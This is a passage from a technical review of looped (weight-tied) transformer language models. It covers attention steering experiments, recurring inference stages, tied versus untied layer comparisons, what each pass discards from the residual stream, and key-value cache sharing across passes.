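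In the graph models, copying the pattern produced E in 77.8% of cases and copying the output produced D in 80.9%. Copying the pattern could also change the size of the step. Copying the patterns from a run steered to move two nodes into a run steered to move one raised the share of two-step answers from 0.1% to 65.9%. Copying in the opposite direction raised the share of one-step answers from 0.5% to 78.5%. These averages come from three models chosen because they had learned both kinds of step.

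They repeated the test on Ouro-2.6B with sentences about people passing a letter to one another. They lightly fine-tuned the model on questions about one to four transfers, froze it, and trained a linear map applied before passes two to four. The table shows how many of 256 questions about eight transfers the model then answered correctly.

| Run | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No steering | 0 |
| Full steering | 251 |
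| No steering, with attention patterns from the steered run | 248 |
| Full steering, with attention patterns from the unsteered run | 0 |

The researchers copied the patterns of only 16 heads, all on the fourth pass. Patterns from the wrong pass or from an unrelated set of transfers produced no correct answers.

Steering therefore changes Ouro's answer mainly through attention. The result is weaker evidence that Ouro performs a different operation on each pass. By the fourth pass, the steered run has probably traced most of the transfers, so its attention pattern may just point to the sentence that names the right person. Copying that pattern into the unsteered run would then give it the location of the answer but not the procedure for finding it.

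### Stages that recur within each pass

Released looped models show much more repetition. In standard transformers, earlier researchers had found that layers at different depths tend to do different jobs, which they called stages of inference. Blayney and colleagues looked for these stages in looped models. One of their measures was how widely each layer spreads its attention:

Mixing score = average over tokens i of H(A_i) / log i.

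A_i is token i's attention distribution over itself and the tokens before it, and H is the entropy of that distribution, which measures how spread out it is. The score is 0 if each token attends to a single token and 1 if each attends equally to all the tokens available to it.

The scores rose and fell in the same sequence on every pass, and each layer's score soon became nearly constant from one pass to the next. Linear probes for answering science questions worked best on states from the middle of a pass, while next-token predictions improved towards the end of the pass. Standard models go through a similar sequence once over their whole depth.

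Ouro's cycle resembled the sequence of stages in the Llama models, although its developers had trained it as a loop from the start. The retrofitted Llama kept the stages of the model it came from. Its separate first and last layers handled the first and last stages, and the loop repeated the middle ones. Parcae's cycle matched that of a control model with the same number of parameters that ran its block only once. Huginn also repeated its stages, but they didn't resemble those of any standard model the researchers examined.

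As with the lens comparisons, passes can look alike simply because the state has settled. Zhang and colleagues demonstrated this problem with 64 looped models that all solved their training tasks. On longer inputs, some models failed completely and others solved every one, but measures of similarity between passes did not predict which models would succeed. The early passes are therefore more informative. Ouro-1.4B is also more informative because it repeats its stages within its trained depth without reaching a fixed point. When Blayney and colleagues ran Ouro far beyond its four trained passes, its stages drifted.

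Olszowiec and colleagues examined individual attention heads in eight looped models: four versions of Ouro, plus Huginn, Parcae, Rec-OLMo and LoopUS, a carry loop made from the standard model Qwen3-1.7B. They used eight statistics to describe where each head in the last layer of the block attended. They divided how much these statistics changed between passes by how much they differed between two heads. A ratio near 0 means the head keeps its role, and a ratio near 1 means it changes as much as if it were a different head.

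The ratios ranged from 0.02 for Rec-OLMo to 0.44 for Ouro-1.4B, and every model's heads kept their identities more consistently than chance would predict. About half the movement was a drift shared by all the heads, and removing it lowered Ouro-1.4B's ratio to 0.24. In Ouro and LoopUS, the rest of the movement was almost the same on every prompt, so each pass has its own small, fixed adjustment. The study covered only the last layer of each block, which has to prepare an output on the final pass, so heads in earlier layers may vary more.

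### Keeping a role while changing the target

A head can do the same kind of work on every pass while attending to different things. For example, a head that finds the successor of the current node attends to the record for A on one pass and the record for B on the next. Its mixing score is 0 both times because it attends to a single record on each pass. General descriptions of a head's behavior, such as this score, can therefore miss changes in what it attends to.

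Olszowiec and colleagues gave Ouro-1.4B prompts that stated the answer to a question and measured how much the last token attended to that answer. Attention to the answer increased 16-fold within two passes, even though the heads largely kept their roles. Stable roles are therefore compatible with the better queries that Mu and Wang found on later passes.

The graph models that switched between one step and two changed more than their target. Released models look more repetitive partly because of the size of their blocks. Ouro's block has enough layers to fit all the stages of a standard model into one pass, while a one-layer block has to spread them over several.

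A shared layer can behave differently from pass to pass in a vision transformer, which processes patches of an image instead of words. Byra, Olszowiec and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Single-Block Recurrence in Vision Transformers for Image Recognition*, trained a model that ran a single layer 12 times. Its attention located the main object best around the middle passes, but its accuracy at naming the object kept rising until the last pass, even as attention to the object weakened. The same MLP neurons responded to simple textures on early passes and to more structured patterns on later ones.

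The single layer reached 77.9% accuracy on the ImageNet benchmark, compared with 78.9% for 12 distinct layers with ten times as many parameters. When the models were half as wide, the single layer reached 68.1% and the distinct layers 78.2%. A wide layer seems able to fit several functions that a narrow one can't, as the construction by Saunshi and colleagues would suggest.

*Same path, different walk* (Olszowiec, Byra and colleagues, 2026) uses heart recordings to compare an untied model, which has 12 distinct layers, with a looped model that runs one layer 12 times. The two models were equally accurate at choosing among five diagnoses. Successive passes of the loop corresponded to successive layers of the untied model, and the loop never returned to an earlier stage. But the loop's passes changed the state in more similar ways than the untied model's layers did. On a scale where 1 means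 identical structure, the similarity between updates rose from 0.65 to 0.99 in the looped model and stayed between 0.22 and 0.43 in the untied model. Some of the rise probably came from the state settling.

### Most tokens are decided on the first pass

If a pass already goes through every stage, a second pass might have little left to do. Olszowiec and colleagues checked this by recording when each model's top choice for each answer token stopped changing. In six of the eight models, the top choice was final on the first pass for 76 to 89% of answer tokens. Later passes mostly strengthened the chosen token, and 73 to 88% of the total change in these models' predictions came after the choice was final.

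In LoopUS, only 33% of tokens were decided after one pass, but 96% were decided after two. Huginn also began at 33%, and took 8 to 11 passes to reach 90%. Depth may explain part of this. A single pass through Huginn, including the layers outside the loop, uses 8 layers, compared with 14 in Rec-OLMo, 24 in Parcae and 24 or 48 in Ouro. But LoopUS uses 28 layers on its first pass, so depth can't be the whole explanation.

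Later passes can still be important despite these high percentages. Many words in an answer are easy to predict, and a few hard ones can determine whether it is right. If the first pass decides 85% of a 100-token answer, later passes still change the model's choice for 15 tokens. On Mu and Wang's two-hop questions, later passes corrected most of Ouro-1.4B's errors.

Later passes can also make predictions worse. When the 1.4-billion-parameter version of Ouro with extra reasoning training predicted the next token of the prompt, later passes corrected 7.0% of predictions but spoiled 9.1%. The Ouro models with this training also don't seem to use their extra passes more on harder problems, at least judging by how often their top choice changed. The number of changes per token differed by less than 0.08 between the easiest and hardest levels of the MATH benchmark.

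### How untied layers solve the same tasks

The best test of weight tying is to train an untied stack of the same depth for comparison, on a task with known intermediate steps. Sesodia and colleagues compared a four-layer block, run eight times, with a stack of 32 distinct layers. Each model received the links of a 16-node cycle in shuffled order and had to follow up to 15 of them. They trained each model five times with different initial weights.

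At a learning rate of 0.001, the loop learned the task in all five runs and the untied model in none, but at 0.0003 the untied model succeeded in four of five. The untied model mainly needed a lower learning rate, so a comparison at only 0.001 would have made tying seem essential. On cycles of 32 nodes, where backward shortcuts don't help, the untied model never got past one step. One of three looped models reached six steps, and the other two reached at most one.

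Even when both designs succeeded, they worked differently. In the looped model, probes could identify successive nodes a few layers apart. In the untied model, on a four-step walk, probes could identify no node beyond the start in the first 25 layers, then all four between layers 26 and 30. Massoli and colleagues found a similar contrast for stored facts. Measured with the models' own output heads, the readable information reached 95% of its final level at 62 to 98% of the depth in looped models and at 98 to 100% in untied ones.

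An untied model can also progress gradually. When Sesodia and colleagues also supervised the untied model's predictions at layers 8, 16 and 24, it learned the task in two of five runs at the higher learning rate, and its intermediate nodes appeared gradually, though at uneven intervals. Tying was also not the only difference between the models in the original comparison, since the looped model received a signal telling it which pass it was on and began training with some weights set to zero.

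Zhang and colleagues found that tying weights changed how transformers computed running products of permutations. Standard transformers learned to combine neighbouring items, then pairs of pairs, and so on, which takes about five rounds for 32 items. Tied models worked along the sequence from one end, repeating one simple step, even when the researchers gave them the position information needed for the faster method.

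Untied models do well on other tasks. Saunshi and colleagues trained models to add up to 32 three-digit numbers. One layer run 12 times got 99.6% of the 32-number sums right, 12 distinct layers got 100%, and one layer run once got none. This task needs depth, but sharing weights across the layers makes little difference.

### Worse perplexity but better reasoning

Saunshi and colleagues then made the comparison with language models of up to one billion parameters, each trained on 250 billion tokens. They used perplexity, the exponential of the average prediction error, to measure how well the models predicted text. A perplexity of 8 means the model's predictions are as uncertain as an even choice among eight tokens. The other columns in the table give average scores in percent. Closed-book questions test memorized facts, while open-book questions come with a passage that contains the answer.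 The reasoning primitives are simple artificial tasks, such as tracking the values of variables.

| Model | Perplexity | Closed-book | Open-book | Math problems | Reasoning primitives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 distinct layers | 7.40 | 11.2 | 33.9 | 29.3 | 47.5 |
| 12 distinct layers | 8.16 | 8.2 | 26.9 | 26.7 | 35.7 |
| 12 layers run twice | 7.90 | 9.3 | 30.8 | 34.3 | 51.2 |
| 4 distinct layers | 10.12 | 1.8 | 13.8 | 9.7 | 19.4 |
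| 4 layers run six times | 8.79 | 6.7 | 26.2 | 24.8 | 56.9 |
| 24 distinct layers, trained to be alike | 7.38 | 12.5 | 36.2 | 36.4 | 57.2 |

The looped models beat the model with the same number of parameters on every measure. Compared with the 24-layer model, which does the same amount of computation, they had worse perplexity and factual recall but did better on the reasoning primitives. At equal perplexity during training, the looped models still did better on open-book questions and math problems, but not on closed-book questions.

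Prediction error probably increases as more of the network shares weights. Replacing 24 distinct layers with 12 layers run twice raises it by about 0.065 nats, based on the perplexities in the table. *Truncate or Not?* (2026) reports an average increase of only 0.013 nats for models that run some of their layers twice, though those models had much less training data for their size.

The last row of the table is a model whose layers have similar weights but don't share them. Saunshi and colleagues trained 24 distinct layers and added a loss term that fell as each block of four layers became more similar to the next. The blocks' corresponding weights ended up with a cosine similarity of about 0.98 or more. The model matched the perplexity of the ordinary 24-layer model and did better on every group of tasks.

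Two sets of weights with equal length and a cosine similarity of 0.98 still differ by about 20% of that length, which leaves each layer some room to store facts or adjust its computation. When the coefficient on the added term was cut to a tenth, the score on reasoning primitives fell to 42.5%, below that of the ordinary model.

### Models that grow by copying their own layers

Depth growing can also produce a model with similar layers. Developers begin training with a shallow model and repeatedly insert copies of its middle layers. After each insertion, the copies can change independently, so the finished model is untied. *From Growing to Looping* (Kapl, Angelis and colleagues, 2026) compared grown, looped and standard models with 24 layer applications.

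The grown and looped models had similar patterns of activity. The relative size of attention's contribution to the state rose and fell every four layers, which is the size of the copied or looped block. In the grown model and in a model that looped only its middle layers, one layer in every four depended strongly on the outputs of many earlier layers. Later layers also contributed more to the answer than they did in the standard model. Layers that don't share weights can evidently develop a repeating structure if they begin as copies.

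The grown model scored 48.0% on the reasoning primitives, compared with 34.6% for the standard model, and was no worse at predicting text. The looped models scored between 33.8% and 41.2%, so looping helped only in some designs. On math problems, the looped models scored at most 6.9%, while the standard model scored 13.6%. This conflicts with Saunshi and colleagues' math result, so the advantage of looping on reasoning may depend on the training data and the kind of problem.

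Repeating four of the grown model's middle layers at test time as much as doubled its accuracy at copying words, although it had never been trained as a loop. Repeating layers rarely improved the standard model, consistent with the failures Lys and colleagues had found in other standard models. The grown model's middle layers could apparently use their own output as input, even though their weights had been free to diverge.

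Changing the layer order by swapping just one layer in the middle damaged a model that looped all its layers much more than it damaged the grown or standard models. A model with separate layers before and after its loop was about as robust as the grown one. In a fully looped model, the same layers have to begin and end every pass, which may make their order more important.

### What is left for tying to explain

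Results from the grown and regularized models suggest that much of the benefit for reasoning comes from having similar layers, which don't have to be identical. Tying is the simplest way to guarantee that similarity, and it means storing the layers only once. It also seems to favour step-by-step solutions on some tasks where an untied stack learns something else.

Identical weights may matter more for isolated facts, which a loop can look up again on every pass. A grown model might not be able to do this, because a fact learned after the copying could end up in only one of the copies. The regularizer would only partly pull the copies back together. Training both kinds of model on the isolated facts that Kohli and colleagues used would show how close the weights have to be for a fact learned at one depth to become available at another.

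## What each pass computes but does not hand on

In the letter-passing test, copying the attention patterns of 16 heads was enough to produce nearly all of Ouro's correct answers or eliminate them all. Those patterns exist only while a layer is running. The layer adds its result to the state, and the next pass receives the state without the attention patterns and neuron activations that produced it. Every untied transformer has the same limitation, so we need to determine whether reusing the weights makes it worse.

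### From a pattern to a write

An attention head computes the weighted average

o = α_1 v_1 + α_2 v_2 + …,

where α_j is the weight on token j and v_j is its value. A final matrix brings o back to the width of the state, and the layer adds the result. The state receives the weighted average but never the weights themselves.

Suppose three tokens have the values (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1). A head with the pattern (½, ½, 0) splits its attention between the first two tokens and outputs

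½(2, 0) + ½(0, 2) = (1, 1).

A head with the pattern (0, 0, 1) attends only to the third token and also outputs (1, 1). The two heads attend to different tokens but output the same vector, so no later layer can recover from that vector which tokens the head attended to.

In long texts, some different attention patterns must produce the same head output. With 1,000 tokens in view, a pattern has 1,000 weights, of which 999 can vary freely because all the weights must sum to one. If the head's output has 128 numbers, keeping it fixed imposes 128 conditions. That leaves at least 871 independent ways to change the pattern slightly without changing the output.

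The MLP loses detail in the same way. Suppose the state has two numbers and the MLP has three neurons, which write along (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The activations (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) both write (1, 1). In general, the activations of an MLP with m neurons can change in at least m − d independent directions without affecting a state of width d.

Two features of Ouro keep a little more of what it computes out of the state. Each activation in its MLP is the product of two numbers, which can't be recovered from the product alone. Blayney and colleagues also show that Ouro rescales the output of attention and of the MLP before adding it to the state, so doubling every neuron's activation in a layer would not change the vector the layer writes.

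### How much Ouro leaves behind

We can see the scale of this by counting the numbers that Ouro-2.6B computes for one token. *LoopKV* (2026), a study of compressing looped models' caches, reports that Ouro-1.4B has 16 heads with 128 numbers each. ByteDance's researchers made Ouro-2.6B by duplicating Ouro-1.4B's 24 layers, so its layers have the same shape. Its 2.6 billion parameters imply about 5,200 to 5,900 neurons per layer, and we use 5,500.

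| For one token with 1,000 tokens in view | One layer | One pass | Four passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 16,000 | 768,000 | 3.1 million |
| Neuron activations | about 5,500 | about 264,000 | about 1.1 million |
| Numbers in the state at the end | 2,048 | 2,048 | 2,048 |

Each pass computes about a million internal numbers, including attention weights and neuron activations, and hands on 2,048, a ratio of roughly 500 to 1. The ratio is lower for shorter texts because each layer computes fewer attention weights. With only ten tokens in context, a layer has 160 attention weights, and neuron activations make up nearly all of the count.

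These figures overstate how much information disappears. Many attention weights are close to zero, and the layer computes all of them from the states it receives, so they contain no information that those states lack. A later layer might be able to recompute an earlier pattern. If a head attends to the third token on one prompt and to the first two on another, something in the states must differ between the prompts. The head only adds to the state, so that difference remains until a later layer cancels it.

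Suppose, however, that a researcher changes the pattern directly, forcing the head in the example to use (0, 0, 1) instead of (½, ½, 0) and leaving everything else alone. The state after the layer is exactly the same. The change doesn't affect the processing of later tokens either, because the key–value cache stores keys and values but not patterns, so the model's output cannot indicate that anything happened.

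### The same loss in an untied stack

These calculations do not depend on tied weights, so looping neither causes nor repairs the loss of internal numbers. An untied transformer with 192 layers of the same shape would also compute 4.2 million internal numbers for the token and end with 2,048. Its layer 49 would receive no attention patterns from layer 1, just as the first layer of Ouro's second pass receives none from the first pass.

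A looped model discards more than an untied model with the same number of parameters. Ouro's 48 layers run four times, so they produce four times as many patterns and activations as 48 layers that run once. The difference comes from the extra computation, so an untied model that did as much computation would discard just as much.

Weight tying could still help a model recompute an earlier attention pattern. Recomputing layer 5's pattern requires layer 5's query and key matrices. In an untied stack, no later layer has these matrices unless training happens to produce similar ones. A loop runs layer 5 again on the next pass, so it can reproduce the pattern more easily, but tied weights also have a drawback.

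### Losing track of the pass that wrote something

The drawback follows from how writes to the residual stream are summed. This is derived from the equations, not measured in a trained model.

Take one MLP neuron that writes along a vector w of length 1. If it fires at 0.7 on pass one and 0.2 on pass two, the state receives

0.7w + 0.2w = 0.9w.

The state would contain 0.9w whether the neuron fired at 0.7 and then 0.2, at 0.2 and then 0.7, or at 0.45 both times. It keeps the total but not how much each pass contributed. Rescaling the state at the loop boundary changes the total without separating the two contributions. For example, if Ouro halved the state between the two passes, firing at 0.7 and then 0.2 would leave 0.55w.

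In an untied stack, the neurons in two different layers usually write along different vectors, w_1 and w_2. If the cosine between them is 0.02, a typical value, reading 0.7w_1 + 0.2w_2 along w_1 gives 0.704 and along w_2 gives 0.214. A later layer can therefore recover both contributions almost exactly if nothing else in the state interferes.

The designs differ only in degree, because untied layers can also resemble one another, as in the model that Saunshi and colleagues trained to have similar layers. If two neurons' write vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.98, the part of the second vector perpendicular to the first has about a fifth of the second's length. When the second neuron fires at 0.2, it adds only about 0.04 in that perpendicular direction, which other features could easily hide.

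A looped model can also work around this problem. On pass two, the earlier layers receive 0.7w on its own and could copy that value to another direction before the neuron fires again. Neurons that fire on only one pass could also mark when something happened. But the model has to learn these solutions in training, and they take up neurons and space in the state.

### Telling the passes apart

A loop can keep a record of this kind only if its layers have information about which pass they are on. The equations for Ouro in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Shared Memory in Looped Transformers* (2026) contain no pass number. Between passes, the model only rescales the state.

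Ouro's heads make small adjustments on each pass that are almost the same for every prompt. Olszowiec and colleagues found that these adjustments had a correlation between prompts of 0.95 to 0.98 in the carry loops Ouro and LoopUS, compared with 0.29 to 0.69 in the re-read loops. Something in the carry loops' state must therefore distinguish the passes regardless of the prompt. It could be a dedicated counter or a side effect of how far the computation has progressed.

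Geiping and colleagues found that some tokens in Huginn had states that drifted steadily in one direction. They called these tokens sliders and suggested that the model could use the drift to count passes. Blayney and colleagues then classified every token in the GSM8K test questions and found that only about 0.02% did not settle, and about half of those were sliders. They chose the classification thresholds by eye, so the exact figures are uncertain, but sliders seem far too rare to serve as a general counter.

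Designers can also give the model the pass number directly. The simplest way is to add a different vector p_r to the state at the start of each pass r. Sesodia and colleagues gave their looped models a signal that indicates the pass number. *Tying the Loop* (Jaggi, 2026) describes other methods. RingFormer adjusts the shared block with small matrices specific to each pass, and another design changes the normalization according to the pass number.

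Such a signal indicates which pass is running, but it doesn't label what is already in the state, so a total of 0.9w still doesn't show which pass wrote what. To record where a write came from, the block has to use the signal while writing. For example, one neuron could fire only on pass one and another, with a different write vector, only on pass two. Representing the same feature then takes twice as many neurons.

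The per-pass corrections in *Relaxed Recursive Transformers* act more directly, because they can make a neuron write along a slightly different vector on each pass. But with a rank-8 correction, the pass-specific parts of thousands of neurons' write vectors all lie in the same eight dimensions. Eight dimensions are enough to mark which pass wrote something, but too few to keep a separate record for every neuron.

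### Does the lost origin matter for predicting text?

One of Jaggi's experiments gives indirect evidence about the disadvantage. He trained small mixture-of-experts models that were 32 layers deep. Each layer had 32 small MLPs, called experts, and a router that chose eight of them for each token. The first two and last two layers always had their own weights. The table compares a fully untied model of 488 million parameters with models in which two layers alternated through the 28 middle positions, so each ran 14 times.

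| What the repeated layers share | Parameters | Increase in loss | Top choice of expert agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, attention and router | 121 million | 0.121 | 78.5% |
| Experts and attention | 121 million | 0.116 | 15.5% |
| Experts only | 148 million | 0.058 | 8.7% |

The last column shows how often two runs of the same layer gave the same expert the highest score for a token. With a separate router for each run, the highest-scoring expert usually differed between runs. The runs therefore used different neurons, which write along different vectors, and this should have made them easier for later layers to distinguish. But the separate routers reduced the loss by only 0.005. Separate attention weights, which added 27 million parameters, halved the increase in loss.

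Repeated MLPs writing along the same directions seems to matter little for predicting ordinary text. The evidence is indirect because Jaggi did not test whether later layers used information about where a write came from, and every run kept its own normalization weights, which already gave the model one way to tell writes apart. The shared directions might also matter more in a task where the order of the steps determines the answer.

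### How a settled loop recreates its patterns

If the state hardly changes from one pass to the next, the same query and key matrices should produce nearly the same attention pattern. Blayney and colleagues proved a limit on how much the pattern can change.

Let X_t contain the inputs to one attention head for all tokens on pass t, and let M be the product of the head's query and key matrices. Its scores are X_t M X_tᵀ/√d, where d is the length of a query. If Δ is the change in the inputs since the previous pass, X_t − X_{t−1}, then the scores change by

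(Δ M X_tᵀ + X_{t−1} M Δᵀ) / √d.

Both terms contain Δ, so the change in the scores goes to zero as the inputs settle. Suppose the inputs never exceed a size B, and let κ be the size of M. The scores can then change by at most 2Bκ/√d times the size of Δ. Softmax, the function that turns scores into weights, changes by at most half as much as its input. This gives

‖pattern_t − pattern_{t−1}‖ ≤ (Bκ/√d) ‖X_t − X_{t−1}‖.

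The proof uses the tied weights when it applies the same M to both passes. Two layers of an untied model have different matrices, M_a and M_b, which adds a term

X(M_a − M_b)Xᵀ / √d

to the difference in scores. This term doesn't shrink as the states become more alike. Two untied layers can receive exactly the same state and still attend to completely different tokens.

The bound is very loose until the loop has almost settled. For 1,000 tokens with Ouro's width and head size, B is about 1,430, assuming that normalization gives each token's input a typical length of √2048. Even if κ is 1, the bound allows the pattern to change by up to 126 times as much as the inputs. But two patterns over 1,000 tokens can't differ by more than about 45 on this measure, so the bound excludes nothing until the inputs change by less than about 0.35, or 0.025% of their total size. It explains why patterns must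 eventually settle, but puts almost no limit on how much they change in the first few passes.

Blayney and colleagues compared the attention patterns of every pair of layer applications over eight passes, averaged over heads and 256 GSM8K problems. In Huginn, Parcae, the retrofitted Llama and Ouro-1.4B, each layer's pattern was most similar to its own pattern on other passes. On a map of all the pairs, these matches appeared as diagonal stripes spaced one block apart.

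Convergence can't explain Ouro's stripes, because Ouro's state keeps changing. But averaging over heads may hide important changes. Many heads in language models attend mainly to the first or previous token, and their attention patterns would look similar on every pass even if a few other heads had started attending to a new fact.

Recomputing a pattern is also different from storing it. Suppose a loop has settled, and the head from the earlier example uses the pattern (½, ½, 0) on every pass. On pass 20, a researcher forces the head to use (0, 0, 1), and it still writes the same vector. On pass 21, the head computes (½, ½, 0) again because its query and the keys have not changed. If the model could read this new pattern, it would get the correct pattern for pass 21 but not the one used on pass 20.

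In a loop that hasn't settled, recomputing doesn't reproduce earlier results, even without interference. By pass three, for example, Ouro-1.4B attends much more to an answer stated in the prompt than it did on pass one. Rerunning the same head gives its current attention pattern, and the earlier pattern can be recovered only if the state still contains whatever produced it.

### What the cache keeps for later tokens

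The cached keys and values are a second record of each pass. On pass three, a new token can attend to the keys and values that earlier tokens produced on pass three, including detail that later passes removed from those tokens' states. The cache does not record which tokens each token attended to.

Storing all of this takes a lot of memory, so several groups have tested how much of it a looped model needs. Their experiments also show how much the keys and values differ between passes. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* reports an experiment that kept all four caches for the prompt but only one for the tokens that Ouro-1.4B generated. The table gives the model's accuracy in percent on two mathematics benchmarks.

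| Cache kept for generated tokens | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| All four passes | 78.9 | 82.4 |
| Last pass only | 78.9 | 80.4 |
| Average of the four passes | 78.7 | 78.5 |
| First pass only | 18.7 | 8.4 |

The large drop in the bottom row shows that new tokens rely on what later passes computed for earlier tokens. When the model keeps only the last pass, a new token reads the results of pass four even on its own first pass. This works because passes one and four share the same key matrix, so queries from pass one can still match keys from pass four if the states of the two passes are similar enough.

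The same shortcut failed on the prompt, where sharing caches lowered the GSM8K score by more than 10 points. It also does much worse in other studies. O'Neill and Reid (2026), in *Looped Latent Attention*, found that reusing the last pass's keys and values everywhere reduced Ouro-1.4B's GSM8K accuracy from 79.4% to zero. They probably shared the prompt's cache too, since the average score on multiple-choice questions, which need almost no generated text, fell from 64.6% to 44.3%. Sharing it would explain part of the conflict between the results, though a fall to zero is much larger than the drop the Ouro researchers reported.

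Sharing only the generated tokens' caches may also be less safe than the table suggests. *Hybrid Latent Attention for Looped Language Models* (2026) reports that it is unreliable for long answers, and *LoopKV* found significant losses on several benchmarks when it reused the last pass's cache. A small error in each token's cache affects every later token, so errors have more time to build up in a long answer.

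O'Neill and Reid also tested a way to preserve the differences between passes using no more memory than storing only the last pass. For one head at one token, the four passes produce 1,024 numbers, 4 × 128 for the keys and as many for the values. The last pass accounts for 256 of them. They trained a small encoder to compress all 1,024 into 256, along with a separate decoder for each pass. With the encoder, the model scored 80.0% on GSM8K, about the same as with the full cache.

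So the keys and values change from pass to pass in ways the model needs, but the changes are regular enough to compress. This regularity seems to come partly from tying the weights. When O'Neill and Reid instead shared keys and values between neighbouring layers, with the same amount of memory, accuracy was 66.0%. Even their method had trouble with long answers at first, scoring 43% on MATH-500, but this rose to 66% after they trained the encoder on text written by the compressed model.

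Geiping and colleagues used a cruder method with Huginn. They gave it a fixed number of cache slots, such as 16, and let pass 17 overwrite the entries of pass 1, pass 18 those of pass 2, and so on. Its scores on GSM8K and a conversation benchmark did not fall, although they had not trained it to work this way. This is probably because Huginn's state settles, so its later passes produce nearly the same keys and values. But according to *BeNice! Closing Looping's Inference-Memory Gap via KV-Sharing* (2026), it is poorly understood why some looped models allow sharing and others do not.

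Sharing a cache is more reliable when the model is trained to do it. *LoopFold* (2026) trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model to reuse some of its earlier caches, which reduced the number of caches from seven to five and raised perplexity only from 7.62 to 7.68. Refreshing the entries of the latest 64 tokens brought perplexity down to 7.63. *LSTM-Style Looped Transformers with Shared KV Caches* (2026) describes a model with a single cache for its whole loop. The model did worse when it continued a text from that cache than when it processed the text with full caches, because training had mostly used cache entries from ordinary attention. Training the two kinds of entry to match removed 81 to 89% of the difference.

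Some looped designs give later passes direct access to what the first pass computed. *Architectures and KV Replay for Depth-Recurrent Language Models* (2026) describes the Parallel Loop Transformer, which keeps the first pass's cache and uses it on every later pass, along with more recent information about nearby tokens. A token on pass three can attend to values from pass one, even if the state no longer contains them. In another design, MELT, each layer has one cache, which a learned gate updates on every pass. The cache therefore mixes information from different passes, much as the residual stream does.

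In Mixture-of-Recursions, a router sets the number of passes for each token, so the cache's contents depend on where each token stops. A token that stops after one pass has no keys or values from pass two, so tokens that continue must either ignore it or use its keys and values from pass one.

Standard transformers can also share a cache between their distinct layers, using Cross-Layer Attention and related methods. Geiping and colleagues point out that these models usually have to be trained for it from scratch, while models with tied weights can sometimes share a cache without any further training.

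### Handing on more than one state

Some designs add another connection between layers instead. RealFormer, which Ruining He and colleagues introduced in 2020 for standard transformers, hands on information about the attention patterns themselves. Each head adds the previous layer's scores to its own before turning them into weights:

S_l = Q_l K_lᵀ/√d + S_{l−1}.

The patterns (½, ½, 0) and (0, 0, 1) come from different scores, so the next layer would receive that difference even though both heads wrote the same vector. But the scores, like the state, are a running sum, so after several layers a head receives the total and not the separate patterns. The method works equally well with distinct layers, and it still discards the MLP activations.

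Other designs keep what each layer wrote. Ouyang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Loopback Transformer*, compare several of them in looped models. They write δ_i for the update that the i-th layer application adds to the state. In an ordinary loop, each update enters the sum with a weight of one. The Loopback Transformer stores every update separately and computes the next state as

h = h_0 + c_0 δ_0 + c_1 δ_1 + c_2 δ_2 + …,

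where h_0 is the state that entered the loop. The weights c_i depend on the updates' content and on how many passes ago the model wrote them. After each pass, the total weight available to older updates shrinks by a fixed factor.

With this method, the firings of 0.7 and 0.2 from the earlier example remain in separate entries, 0.7w and 0.2w. The model could weight the first by 1 and the second by 0.5, which a plain loop can't do. But the next layer still receives only their weighted sum, so it can't compare the entries directly. Each stored update is also no wider than the state, and the patterns and activations that produced it are still not stored.

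Storing the full states instead of the updates would give less control. The state after one layer is h_0 + δ_0, and after two it is h_0 + δ_0 + δ_1. Both states include δ_0, so any weighted average of them contains all of it, and the weights can change only the amount of δ_1.

Attention Residuals, an earlier design for standard transformers, also stores updates, but its weights for the updates and the original input must sum to one, so giving the updates more weight reduces the input's share. Hyper-Connections carries several states and learns how to mix them, which states each layer reads, and where to write each update. With two states, a loop could write 0.7w to the first on pass one and 0.2w to the second on pass two. Hyperloop adapts this idea to looped models. MeSH, as Jaggi describes it, has a separate memory and controls access to it with different routers on each pass.

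Ouyang and colleagues trained untied and looped models with the same number of layer applications on the same amount of text. The table shows five designs' prediction error in nats, where lower is better. The version of Hyper-Connections in the table restricts how the states can mix.

| Design | 191M: 4 layers run 4 times | 374M: 14 layers run twice | 778M: 21 layers run twice |
|---|---|---|---|
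| Untied, ordinary addition | 2.624 | 2.440 | 2.264 |
| Plain loop | 2.680 | 2.437 | 2.274 |
| Loop with Attention Residuals | 2.640 | 2.417 | 2.253 |
| Loop with Hyper-Connections | 2.625 | 2.412 | 2.245 |
| Loopback | 2.619 | 2.401 | 2.240 |

The sizes given are those of the untied models, and the looped models have 40 to 56% as many parameters in their layers. All three additions improved on the plain loop at every size. At the smallest size, where each looped layer ran four times, the loop with Loopback matched the untied model.

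This doesn't show that the extra connections repair a weakness specific to looping, because Ouyang and colleagues added them only to the looped models. Attention Residuals and Hyper-Connections also work in untied models, and might have improved those just as much. Some of the gains may also depend on training details. Ouyang and colleagues note that Hyperloop's developers, in their own tests, saw its advantage over a standard transformer disappear when they changed the initial weights and adjusted the learning rate.

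Loopback's two parts were also tested separately. In the smallest model, using fixed weights that shrank after each pass gave an error of about 2.622, only 0.003 higher than with the full design. When the model chose the weights by content but did not shrink them, the error was about 2.662. Most of the improvement therefore came from shrinking the weight of older updates, which kept repeated updates from piling up. Choosing among the stored updates by content added very little.

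## How long information lasts from one pass to the next

The Loopback Transformer did better when it gradually reduced the weight of older updates. Many looped models similarly weaken older information without storing any updates, because the matrix that mixes the prompt back into the state also shrinks what was already there. How long information lasts therefore depends on the connection between passes as well as on the layers.

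### How a write fades

Prairie, Novack and colleagues (2026), in *Parcae*, describe a looped model as a dynamical system, in which a fixed rule turns each state into the next:

x_{t+1} = A x_t + B e + R(x_t, e).

Here x_t is the state after t passes and e is the encoded prompt. The matrix A determines how much of the old state carries over, and B determines how the prompt enters. R is the nonlinear part, which includes everything attention and the MLPs add.

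A plain residual connection copies the state unchanged, so A is the identity matrix, I. This is true of each layer in an ordinary untied transformer and each pass in a simple carry loop, so information written to the state stays there until something cancels it.

In re-read loops such as Rec-OLMo, a matrix combines the old state with the prompt. The half that multiplies the old state, A, need not preserve it. If A halves the state, a write w shrinks to 0.5w after one pass, 0.25w after two and about 0.03w after five. The prompt doesn't fade, because the loop adds its contribution, Be, again on every pass. The total grows from Be to 1.5Be and then 1.75Be, approaching 2Be. After enough passes, the state would consist mostly of the prompt and R's recent additions.

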